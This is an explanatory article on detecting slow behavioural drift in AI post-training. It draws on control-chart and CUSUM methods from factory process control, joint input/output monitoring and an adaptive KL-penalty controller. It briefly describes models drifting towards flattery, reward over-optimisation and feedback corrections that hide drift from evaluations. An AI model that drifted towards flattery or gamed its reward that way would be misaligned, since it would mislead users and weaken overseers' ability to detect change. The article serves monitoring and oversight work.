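# Detecting slow behavioural drift in closed-loop AI training

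## How feedback-driven training works and what drift means in it

Behavioural drift is a gradual, unintended change in what an AI model does, in which small changes at each training step add up to a large one. It is a concern especially in closed-loop training, where the measured results of one step determine the correction at the next. A thermostat is a simple closed loop that measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off accordingly. Companies train language models in a much larger loop, scoring a model's answers, adjusting the model and repeating this thousands of times. These corrections can keep the score steady while something else slowly changes, and people may overlook the change for a long time because no single step looks wrong. Statisticians have studied how to detect slow change since the 1920s, mostly for factories, and their methods also work for model training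 with some adjustment.

### Training after pretraining

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Its developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit that text. After pretraining alone, a model mostly just continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) compares how two models complete an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with an executive order, a deadline set by Congress and remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then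 stops.

The later stages are called post-training, and Lambert divides them into three methods. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and adjust the parameters so that the model gives each successive token of the good answer a higher probability. Training minimises the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, according to the formula in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026). SFT does not score the model's own attempts, so feedback enters only when developers look at the result and choose the next batch of demonstrations.

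Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model answers a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number, the reward, and an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) makes well-rewarded answers more probable. Researchers call the model in this setting the policy. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses that word for the whole distribution of answers that a model might give to a prompt. Drift is a change in that distribution, so a single answer rarely reveals it.

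In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes indirectly from people. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect human preferences, typically by having people pick the better of two answers, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Then they have the language model produce new answers, score them with the reward model, and update the language model to earn higher scores, usually with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization skips the reward model; as *WildTrace* (2026) describes it, training directly raises the probability of the preferred answer over that of the less-preferred one.

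The reward model is a stand-in. Nobody can write down exactly what people want from an answer, so training maximises a score that imitates the judgements of some people on some answers. Lambert calls this reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, in which the score goes on rising after the answers have stopped getting better. The usual safeguard is a penalty on how far the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, most often the one with which reinforcement learning began. The measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

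$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to answer $a$, and $q(a)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. It measures how far the behaviour has moved but not in which direction. For example, if the reference model replies formally half the time and casually half the time, a trained model that replies formally 90 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), and so does one that replies casually 90 per cent of the time.

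Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check that a program can carry out, such as comparing a sum with the known answer or running a piece of code against its tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) puts the aim in one line, as the average over the model's answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,D\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. RLHF has the same shape, with the reward model's score in the place of $r$. A check of this sort removes the guesswork about human taste, though only for the thing it checks. If it looks at the final answer alone, then tone, wording and the reasoning on the way to the answer all go unscored.

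The most common optimiser for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It drops the critic, a second network that PPO trains to estimate how much reward to expect. The critic is typically as large as the policy itself, and dropping it roughly halves the memory and computation of training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). GRPO instead draws a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. The update raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones in proportion to these differences. (GRPO usually also divides the differences by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes only the scale.) When all eight answers are correct,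 or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the prompt contributes no update, as *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out.

A list of prompts is an incomplete record of what went into the model. Even if the list stays the same throughout training, the data that updates the model changes. Easy prompts stop contributing as the model masters them, hard ones start contributing once it begins to solve them, and the answers are always the model's own latest ones. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning of this kind changes which data the model learns from.

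### Two loops

Training involves two feedback loops that run at very different speeds. The inner loop automatically samples answers, computes rewards, updates the parameters, and repeats. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point in training. In the outer loop, developers test a checkpoint, read the evaluation results and perhaps user complaints, and then rewrite a reward, add or remove data, or raise the weight $\beta$. One pass through the outer loop may take days or weeks.

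Control engineers describe any such loop by what goes into the process and what comes out of it. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, applies their notation to training in a toy model of two equations:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-u_t+\xi_t,\qquad y_t=c^{\top}w_t+v_t$$

The parameters at step $t$ are $w_t$. The optimiser subtracts an update $u_t$, and the random choice of training examples adds noise $\xi_t$. People observe $y_t$, a score for behaviour such as toxicity, which depends on the parameters through $c$ and includes measurement noise $v_t$. The supervisor wants $y_t$ to stay near a target, which control engineers call the setpoint. No real language model is linear in this way, and Perrier concedes that critics think such systems are too large and irregular for classical control theory. In this simplified model, the parameters affect $y_t$ only when they move along $c$, so they can move far in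 other directions without changing the score.

Perrier treats the update itself as the input, but a person cannot read a list of billions of small parameter changes. The optimiser computes the update from the rewards, the penalty weight and the training data, which a person can read, so it is more practical to count those as the inputs of the inner loop. The outputs are the model's answers and any measurements of them, such as their length, the share that is correct, or the rate of some behaviour. The reward that the optimiser receives for each answer is an input, but the average reward that developers plot to track the model's progress is an output.

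In the outer loop, the inputs are the developers' adjustments, and the outputs are evaluation results and reports from use. A user's prompt is not an input in this sense. Perrier likewise describes how faults found at the level of behaviour or social effects lead to corrections at lower levels, such as in the choice of training data. The outer loop is probably much less well documented than the inner one. Software can easily log every reward and every value of $\beta$, but a decision to tone something down may be recorded only in somebody's notes.

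### Drift, faults and learning

Soubki and colleagues define a trait as any property of a prompt and its answer that a scoring function can measure. Their examples include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The level of a trait is its average score over many prompts and answers, and drift is a slow, unintended change in that level.

Drift is easy to distinguish from a sudden fault, at least in principle. If a programmer reverses the sign of a reward by mistake, the model gets worse quickly, and an ordinary evaluation of the next checkpoint is likely to show it. Drift is harder to distinguish from intended learning, which can also produce a large change through small, slow steps. For example, a model trained to improve at mathematics might raise its share of correct answers from 30 to 70 per cent over a thousand steps. This is not drift, because the developers wanted the change.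 The definition of drift therefore depends on a target, and on some matters developers do not agree on one.

Slow drift is hard to detect because measurements are noisy. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10 per cent of its answers, and developers test every checkpoint on 500 prompts. Chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the true rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per checkpoint, it doubles after a hundred checkpoints, but the difference between neighbouring checkpoints is far too small to see. A developer who compares each checkpoint only with its predecessor will find nothing wrong at any stage. The evidence of drift is spread across many measurements, and comparing them two at a time discards most of it.

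### Control charts and the cumulative sum

Factories have the same difficulty with the width of a bolt or the strength of a chemical, and their standard tool is the control chart. It plots one measured quantity over time, with a centre line at the usual mean and a limit above and below it. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, from the US standards institute's engineering handbook, explains that the limits are usually set three standard deviations from the centre. If the measurements follow a normal distribution and nothing has changed, a point falls outside the limits with probability 0.0027, or about once in 370 points. Each such point is a false alarm that sends someone looking for a cause that does not exist. A team that charts a hundred traits of a model at every checkpoint should expect a false alarm roughly every fourth checkpoint.

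Wider limits reduce false alarms but lengthen the detection delay, the number of steps between the start of a change and the alarm. Every detection method involves this trade-off. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate it with simulated data whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, a change too small to spot by eye. In that run, their method raised the alarm 60 observations after the shift. With half the threshold, it would have detected the shift sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

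NIST adds that points inside the limits do not prove that all is well. If the first 25 of 30 points lie above the centre line and the last five below it, something systematic is going on, although no point has crossed a limit. A chart that judges each point by itself cannot register this. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the deviations up. In its usual form for an upward change it keeps a running total:

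$$C_i=\max\big(0,\;C_{i-1}+y_i-k\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the latest measurement, in standard deviations above the normal mean. We subtract an allowance $k$, usually half the size of the shift we want to detect, and add the result to the previous total, resetting the total to zero if it would become negative. Under normal conditions, the average deviation is smaller than $k$, so the total keeps falling back to zero. When the mean has risen by more than $k$, the total climbs until it passes a threshold $h$. A second total detects downward shifts in the same way.

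*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, works through a case. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses measurements with a normal mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and from the eighth measurement onwards the mean is about 56.5. The next five readings are 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43 standard deviations above normal. None comes near the limit of three. With $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, the running total goes 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98, 5.91, and the alarm sounds at the twelfth measurement. The same chapter gives the average number of measurements before an alarm for both kinds of chart:

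| Lasting shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Single-point limits | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| none (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A CUSUM chart detects a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as single-point limits do, and it gives fewer false alarms. Single-point limits are slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, so quality engineers often use both, with single-point limits to catch sudden faults and a CUSUM chart to catch slow change.

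Every chart takes some time to detect a change. Xie and colleagues show that when false alarms must be rare, the shortest achievable average delay is inversely proportional to the KL divergence between the measurements after the change and those before it. KL divergence is also used as a penalty in training. For normally distributed measurements, it equals half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

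The figures in the table assume that the mean jumps once and then stays constant, but drift is gradual. In the example of the flattering model, the true rate reaches the three-sigma limit of 14 per cent only at the fortieth checkpoint, although a chance high reading would probably cross the limit sooner. Even without chance variation, a CUSUM total with the settings above passes its threshold at about the eighteenth checkpoint, when the true rate is 11.8 per cent. Two other assumptions cause more trouble for training. The basic theory treats successive measurements as independent, but each checkpoint develops from the one before. It also treats the normal mean as fixed, but the purpose of training is to change some of the model's behaviour. Such a chart therefore suits traits that should stay constant while others improve.

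### Three questions about any case of drift

Someone also has to choose what to chart. The right choice depends on the cause of the drift, which affects what hides it and which records would reveal it. Noise can hide drift, as with the flattering model, but so can a controller that compensates for a fault and keeps the output on target. Output-only monitoring looks for drift in measured behaviour alone. Joint monitoring also examines the rewards, penalty weights, data and adjustments that went into the model over the same period. It can work only if someone has kept records of these inputs.

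A CUSUM chart sums deviations from a target value, called the centre line. In a factory, the product specification sets this line. Developers who cannot say how often a model should flatter, refuse or joke can instead use an early checkpoint as their baseline. The chart can then show that the behaviour has changed since that checkpoint, but they need another way to decide whether the change is drift.

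## A factory process under automatic control

In many factories, a controller, usually a small computer, reads the output of a process and adjusts a valve or heater after every measurement to bring the output back to target. These corrections improve the product, but they also remove from the output the change that a control chart should detect. Tyler (1997) observes in a chemical engineering thesis, *Performance monitoring and fault detection in control systems*, that the control system "often acts to eliminate early warning signs of process changes". Two equations show how this happens and where the change appears instead.

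### How the correction hides the change

Suppose a chemical reactor has to stay at a fixed temperature. Deposits slowly build up on its cooling pipes, and without correction it would get a little hotter all the time. A controller measures the temperature at each step and adjusts the cooling:

$$y_t=u_{t-1}+d_t+e_t,\qquad u_t=u_{t-1}-k\,y_t$$

The output $y_t$ is the temperature's deviation from the target at step $t$. The input $u_t$ is the heating the controller applies, with negative values for cooling. The disturbance $d_t$ is how far the deposits would shift the temperature if nothing corrected it, and $e_t$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which serves as the unit for everything else. The gain $k$ (unrelated to the allowance in a CUSUM chart) is the share of each deviation that the controller corrects at once. Engineers call this method integral control. Tsung (2001),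 in *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes*, lists it among the most popular schemes in industry.

Putting the second equation into the first gives the output one step later:

$$y_{t+1}=(1-k)\,y_t+(d_{t+1}-d_t)+(e_{t+1}-e_t)$$

The disturbance now affects the output only through its change from one step to the next, and any existing deviation shrinks by the factor $1-k$ at each step.

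If the disturbance jumps by $\delta$ and stays there, the output also jumps by $\delta$, but after $n$ more steps only $(1-k)^n\,\delta$ remains. With $k=0.2$, a jump of 2 gives average readings of 2, 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82, falling to about 0.2 ten steps after the jump. A single-point chart with the usual three-sigma limits, which are ±3.16 for this output, has roughly a one in four chance of raising an alarm in the first ten readings, while the jump is still visible. Tsung calls these first few steps a "window of opportunity". After that, the chart is almost no more likely to raise an alarm than it was before the fault, although the fault is still there.

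Slow drift does not push the output far from the target, even briefly. If the disturbance rises by $s$ at every step, the output settles at $y=s/k$ above the target, where the controller removes as much at each step as the disturbance adds. For $s=0.01$ and $k=0.2$, the offset is 0.05, a twentieth of the noise standard deviation. On a single-point chart, about one reading in 366 then falls outside the limits, compared with one in 370 without drift. A CUSUM chart with the usual allowance of 0.5 does not help, because it subtracts ten times the offset at every step.

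The input, meanwhile, keeps moving. At each step the controller subtracts $k$ times the output, which averages $k\times s/k=s$, so the cooling increases as fast as the deposits build up. To judge whether that movement is large, we can compare it with the input's normal variation. Without a disturbance, the input follows $u_t=(1-k)\,u_{t-1}-k\,e_t$, which has a variance of $k/(2-k)$. For $k=0.2$, the variance is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.33.

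| Steps since the drift began | Temperature without control | Temperature with control | Input | Input, in its own standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.05 | −0.96 | 2.9 |
| 300 | 3.00 | 0.05 | −2.96 | 8.9 |
| 500 | 5.00 | 0.05 | −4.96 | 14.9 |

After 500 steps the output looks normal, but the input is about 15 standard deviations from where it began, having crossed its three-sigma limit at about step 104. The temperature of an uncontrolled reactor would have taken about 300 steps to cross its own three-sigma limit. (These figures are averages, with the noise left out.) The drift can therefore be detected sooner by watching the cooling in a controlled reactor than by watching the temperature in an uncontrolled one. Writing the input in terms of the disturbance shows why. It gives $u_t=(1-k)\,u_{t-1}-k\,(d_t+e_t)$, which is an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA)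 of the uncontrolled temperature with the sign reversed. An EWMA gives the latest reading a weight of $k$ and each older reading a little less than the one after it, and this averaging partly cancels the noise but not the drift.

A stronger correction makes drift harder to detect. With $k=0.5$, the offset shrinks to 0.02. The input also becomes noisier, so the same 500 steps of drift shift it by fewer than nine standard deviations.

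In the equations the input can ramp forever, but a real cooling valve can only open so far. If the system can supply at most 5 units of cooling, it reaches that limit shortly after step 500. The temperature then starts to climb by 0.01 per step, and the full effect of any later sudden fault stays in the output. Tsung warns that feedback control can mask defects, failures and drifts until the process fails catastrophically.

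### The input as a running total of the output

Starting from $u_0=0$ and applying the controller's rule again and again gives

$$u_t=-k\sum_{j=1}^{t}y_j$$

The input is the sum of all past outputs, multiplied by $-k$. Tsung points out that a CUSUM chart accumulates the same sum, apart from the constant and the allowance, and uses this to explain why watching the control action can work where watching the output fails.

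Anyone who knows $k$, the starting value and every past output can calculate the input exactly, so the input adds no information. Monitoring the output alone could therefore in principle work as well as monitoring both. In practice it usually works less well, because people normally chart the output without accounting for how the controller works, which greatly affects how the data should be interpreted.

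The 500 outputs from the drifting reactor average 0.05, so they add up to about 25. They are not independent, because each deviation leads to a correction in the opposite direction, which keeps returning the total towards zero. The total equals $-u_t/k$, so its standard deviation under normal conditions is $0.33/0.2$, or about 1.7, however long the record gets. A total of 25 is therefore about 15 standard deviations from zero. Someone who treated the outputs as independent would calculate a standard deviation of about 24 for the total and see nothing unusual.

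The argument also holds only if the record is complete. Someone who has kept only every fiftieth output, or only the last hundred, can no longer compute the sum, but can still read it from the valve. In model training, the nearest equivalent is a penalty weight that software adjusts, since its current value sums up many earlier corrections.

The input contains something really new once people make adjustments of their own. Let $a_t$ be a change that an operator makes by hand, so that

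$$u_t=u_{t-1}-k\,y_t+a_t$$

Suppose the operator has noticed that the reactor tends to run warm and adds 0.01 of cooling at every step, which cancels the drift exactly. The outputs now average zero and their sum has no trend, so no analysis of the temperature record can reveal the deposits. The valve log still shows the cooling increasing by 5 over 500 steps. With both logs, an engineer can also recover the operator's adjustments by subtracting the movement the controller would have made from the valve's actual movement, which gives $a_t=u_t-u_{t-1}+k\,y_t$.

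This case matters most for AI training. The optimiser follows a known rule, but developers also make an adjustment $a_t$ when they notice that a model has become a little too flattering and quietly add data to counter it. If they do this each time the flattery increases, the evaluations will look steady, and the growing amount of corrective data will be the only evidence that something keeps pushing the model towards flattery.

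### Which chart detects a shift first

According to Tsung, MacGregor suggested monitoring the control action in 1991, on the reasoning that a fault would call for larger corrections than usual. Tsung adds a proof that the variation missing from the output really does go into the input. It assumes the best possible controller, the one that minimises the variance of the output, and disturbances of a common type:

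$$d_t=\varphi\,d_{t-1}+a_t-\theta\,a_{t-1}$$

Here $a_t$ is fresh random noise (no longer a hand adjustment), $\varphi$ sets how strongly each disturbance carries over to the next step, and $\theta$ how much of the previous step's noise is taken back. If $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the process before control, $\sigma_y^2$ that of the output under control and $\sigma_u^2$ that of the input, then

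$$\sigma_u^2=\sigma_d^2-\sigma_y^2$$

The total stays the same, and control only moves part of it from one place to the other.

The input chart is not always the better one. Tsung simulated four disturbances 10,000 times each, added a lasting shift of two standard deviations, and measured the average number of steps single-point charts took to raise an alarm. All the charts had the same false-alarm rate, about one in 370 steps.

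| $\varphi$ | $\theta$ | Chart of the input | Chart of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 40.9 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| −0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.8 | −0.5 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

The output chart is faster in three of the four rows. The first row is the closest to the reactor, though, because disturbances with a high $\varphi$ and a positive $\theta$ wander slowly and the best controller for them is close to integral control. Tsung's formulas show that the output in this row settles 0.9 of its own standard deviation above normal, which a single-point chart can hardly detect, while the input settles 2.7 of its own standard deviations from normal. In the last row, the output shift is the larger of the two. A disturbance with $\varphi=-0.8$ tends to change sign at every step, so the best controller is designed for deviations that reverse. When the shift is permanent, the controller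 pushes in the wrong direction and makes the output worse, which makes the fault easier to detect.

The average of 4.6 steps in the second row is a little misleading. By the same formulas, the first output after the shift is nearly five standard deviations from normal, so the chart detects the shift immediately about 96% of the time. In the remaining cases, the controller compensates for the shift before the chart detects it, and the wait is likely to be very long. In the example run that Tsung plots, the output chart did not signal in 50 steps, while the input chart signalled at step 16.

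### Charting input and output together

Few people know their disturbance well enough to pick the right chart in advance. In *Joint Monitoring of PID Controlled Processes* (1999), Tsung, Shi and Wu proposed monitoring both quantities at once and compared two ways to do so. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three kinds of correction that a standard industrial controller combines. According to Tsung, one application was the assembly of throttle position sensors.

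The first method uses Hotelling's $T^2$, a single number for how far a pair of values lies from normal:

$$T^2=\begin{pmatrix}y_t & u_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}y_t\\ u_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the normal variances of output and input and the covariance between them. If both are normally distributed and $\Sigma$ is known, $T^2$ exceeds 11.83 with probability 0.0027, the same false-alarm rate as three-sigma limits. The covariance is what makes this more than two charts in one. A warm reactor and strong cooling may each be within the ordinary range, while the combination is very rare, because strong cooling should have made the reactor cold. For the reactor with $k=0.2$ the formula simplifies to

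$$T^2=(y_t-u_{t-1})^2+9\,u_{t-1}^2$$

The difference $y_t-u_{t-1}$ equals $d_t+e_t$, the temperature the reactor would have had with no control. The chart therefore monitors the process with the correction removed, and its second term also monitors the accumulated correction.

The second method keeps two separate charts and applies Bonferroni's inequality, by which the chance that at least one of two charts gives a false alarm is at most the sum of their separate chances. Each chart therefore gets half of the allowed 0.0027, and the limits move out from 3 to about 3.2 standard deviations:

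$$|y_t|>3.2\,\sigma_y\quad\text{or}\quad|u_t|>3.2\,\sigma_u$$

The reactor equations give a rough comparison of the charts. The table lists the first step at which each chart would pass its limit if there were no noise.

| Change in the disturbance | Output alone | Input alone | Bonferroni pair | $T^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jump of 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| jump of 2 | never | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| drift of 0.01 per step | never | 104 | 111 | 114 |

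Real alarms would often come earlier, since a chance fluctuation can push a reading over the alarm line. Both joint methods detect slow drift slightly later than a chart of the input alone, but they catch a large jump immediately. That seems a good trade-off for anyone who doesn't know which kind of fault to expect.

Neither of the two joint methods is better overall. According to Tsung's summary of the 1999 results, Bonferroni limits may do better when output and input are only weakly correlated, and $T^2$ may do better when the correlation is strong. $T^2$ also needs a good estimate of the covariance, and can do worse than Bonferroni limits without one. Tsung and colleagues examined how well both methods work when the assumed model of the disturbance is wrong, and proposed a rule for choosing between them.

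Separate charts are also easier for people to read. In *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control*, Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2020) studied how jumps and ramps appear in the output and the input under several variants of PID control. They argue that one combined chart may be enough for monitoring, but that separate charts may give a better understanding of how the disturbance and the controller affect the process. In the reactor equations, a proportional correction, which responds only to the latest deviation, reduces a fault without removing it, so a jump leaves a smaller jump in the output and a ramp leaves a gentler ramp. Once the controller has an integral part, a jump fades from the output but remains in the input, while a ramp becomes a small constant offset in the output and a steady climb in the input. The derivative part responds to how fast the output is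 changing, so it alters the first few steps but not where the process settles. Under integral control, a flat output with a climbing input therefore indicates drift, while a flat output with an input that moved once and stayed there points to a single past event.

Later methods use the pattern over time. One extension applies $T^2$ to several recent steps of data together instead of the latest pair. With enough past outputs, the input becomes unnecessary, as the running total implies, but in the drifting reactor a plain sum of recent outputs would have to cover about 140 steps before the drift reached three standard deviations. Each additional value also raises the threshold, from 11.83 for two values to about 26.9 for ten, so a long history makes the chart less sensitive to any one change.

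A control chart can be made more sensitive to a fault if it is designed for the direction in which the fault moves the measurements. Under feedback this direction keeps changing, because a fault appears at first mostly in the output and later mostly in the input. Wang and Tsung's adaptive $T^2$ chart therefore re-estimates the expected shift at every step with an EWMA forecast. In simulations it did better than most conventional charts when shifts changed over time, and it tolerated errors in the estimated parameters. Adapting the expected shift is less risky than letting the alarm threshold follow recent data, because such a threshold can adjust to the drift and stop detecting it.

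*A comparative study of joint monitoring schemes for APC processes* (APC is automatic process control) compares charts based on another statistic, $U$. One version is sensitive to large shifts and the other to small ones, and combining them worked better than $T^2$. This is consistent with the reactor, where a large jump is obvious at the first reading but a small one becomes visible only as the corrections add up.

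### An input that wanders anyway

Everything so far depends on the input staying near one value when nothing is wrong. The reactor's input has a standard deviation of 0.33 because its normal disturbance is zero. Many real disturbances wander, as when raw material varies between deliveries or the weather changes, and a good controller will keep adjusting the input to compensate.

Suppose the disturbance takes a random step up or down each time, with a standard deviation of 0.22. This is a random walk, and $k=0.2$ is the best possible gain for one of this size. The input now wanders with the disturbance, and its expected distance from the start grows with the square root of time, reaching about $0.22\times\sqrt{500}$, or 5, after 500 steps. A drift of 0.01 per step also moves the input by 5 in that time. The drift therefore amounts to one standard deviation here, compared with 15 in the quiet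 reactor, and would take about 4,500 steps to reach three.

Tsung recommends charting the input itself, with limits adjusted to allow for its autocorrelation. An alternative is to forecast the input and chart only the forecast errors, which removes the normal wandering. Tsung attributes a proposal of this kind to Messina and colleagues, but shows that under the best controller the forecast error is the output multiplied by a constant, so the chart has all the weaknesses of an output chart. For the random walk, the best forecast of the next input is the current one, and the controller's rule makes the difference between them $-k\,y_t$.

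That helps with slowly varying disturbances, but no choice of chart helps when the disturbance is a random walk. The output contains an offset of 0.05 in noise of about 1.1, the input contains the sum of the same numbers, and the two records hold no other evidence. Only outside information would help, such as a measurement of the raw material, which could explain part of the wandering. AI training may often have the same problem. Developers constantly change data and rewards for many reasons, so we can infer little from a large movement in an input unless the records also give the reason for each change.

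### Early warning signals under control

Some damage doesn't change any average. Suppose the reactor's pump wears out until each unit of cooling has only half its former effect. The average temperature stays on target, and its standard deviation even falls slightly, from 1.05 to 1.03. But the loop now corrects a tenth of each deviation per step instead of a fifth, so a disturbance takes about seven steps to fade by half, up from three. The input's lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the next, rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If the pump failed completely, this autocorrelation would reach 1 and the temperature would no longer recover from disturbances.

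Researchers who study ecosystems and the climate call this pattern critical slowing down, a loss of resilience that often precedes a collapse. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, asked whether it also appears when a controller is holding a system steady. They cut pieces from the propeller blades of a four-rotor drone and had it hover and follow set courses, in still air and in wind from a large fan. The drone consistently went out of control with about 30 per cent of a blade missing, and sometimes did so at 15 per cent in demanding conditions. At 10 per cent, it flew almost exactly like an undamaged drone.

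Van Beers and colleagues measured rotor speed, which counts as an input here because it comes out of the controller and drives the aircraft. They removed slow trends and calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation in a sliding window of 0.6 seconds. Over 247 flights of about a minute each, the autocorrelation rose with the damage. They report that the probability of a reading from a damaged drone being higher than one from an undamaged drone was 0.59 at 10 per cent damage and 0.76 at 15 per cent, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

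A probability of 0.59 is very weak evidence about any single flight, though it is real evidence across hundreds of them. The statistical tests may also overstate the strength of the result, because they treat one drone's four rotors as independent readings even though one controller drives them all. The effect had the same direction on a second drone with different control software, which could still hover with 55 per cent of a blade missing. The method also detected weaknesses that nobody had introduced on purpose. Damage to the rear rotors raised the autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones, most likely because the battery sits towards the back, and one of the left motors turned out to run 5°C warmer than the rest.

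This method adds to the joint charts a way to detect, without a model of the process, that the correction is weakening. It does not replace them, because a steady drift like the one in the reactor leaves the speed of recovery unchanged, and removing slow trends, the first step in the drone analysis, would remove the drift too. Some failures also lower the autocorrelation. If the reactor's controller overcorrected more and more, each deviation would be followed by one in the opposite direction, and the autocorrelation would fall towards −1.

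van Beers and colleagues list several limits of their own. The signal says nothing about how far away the collapse is or what is causing it, and it needs a reference for normal behaviour, so a system that was already close to instability at the start would give little warning. Someone also has to choose a variable that reveals the change. They think that the best candidates are those between the controller and the process, as rotor speed is, and that finding them remains an open problem for many real systems.

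## The adjustable penalty inside reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some language model training uses a controller much like the reactor's. In RLHF, developers can fix the weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty in advance, or let software adjust it after every update to keep the divergence $D$ from the reference model near a chosen value. In the second case, the divergence corresponds to the reactor's temperature and the weight to the cooling valve.

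### A controller for the KL divergence

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Runs with the same penalty weight but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, they therefore let the weight vary:

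$$e_t=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_t-D^*}{D^*},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+K e_t)$$

Here $D_t$ is the measured divergence, $D^*$ is its target, and the gain $K$ was 0.1. The clip function replaces any error beyond ±0.2 with the nearer limit. The target was 10 nats for the cheerful style and 6 for the descriptive one (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms). The experiments on summarising articles used a fixed weight rather than an adjustable one.

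Suppose the target is 10 nats and the divergence stays at 10.5. The relative error is 0.05, so the penalty weight rises by 0.5 per cent per update. After 500 updates the weight has grown by a factor of $1.005^{500}$, or about 12, while a plot of the divergence is flat and slightly above the target. Those 500 updates are about a quarter of a full run in the style experiments, which had about 1,950 updates (2 million continuations in batches of 1,024).

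Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller, because each change in the logarithm of the weight is roughly proportional to the latest error. The weight itself accumulates those changes:

$$\log\beta_t\approx\log\beta_0+K\sum_{j<t}e_j$$

This is the same integral control as in the reactor, applied to the logarithm of the weight. If the weight has to grow by a fraction $g$ per update to hold the divergence steady, the divergence settles at a relative offset of $g/K$, just as the reactor settled at $s/k$.

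If the output readings scatter by 10 per cent, an offset of 5 per cent is half a standard deviation, which a CUSUM chart detects after about 38 readings on average. An offset of 1 per cent is practically invisible on such a chart, but it would raise the weight by a factor of 1.6 over 500 updates and 7 over a full run. Scatter alone, even if every error were independent of the last, would typically move the weight by a factor of only about 1.6 over the full run.

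Because of the clipping, the weight can change by at most 2 per cent per update, so it needs 35 updates to double. The weight is also a limited record of how far the divergence exceeded its target, since a divergence 20 per cent above target raises it by the same amount as one 200 per cent above.

### What a rising weight can mean

A rising weight means that, without the increase, the optimiser would move the model further from the reference than the target allows. This can happen for several reasons, some of them harmless.

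The simplest is a change in the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues give the formula for the policy that earns the highest penalised reward:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the reference model. Only the ratio of reward to weight matters, so if developers double every reward, the controller has to double the weight to get the same model. If the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence of the best policy is $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. The twelvefold rise in the example could then result from rewards whose spread grew twelvefold, with no change in behaviour at all.

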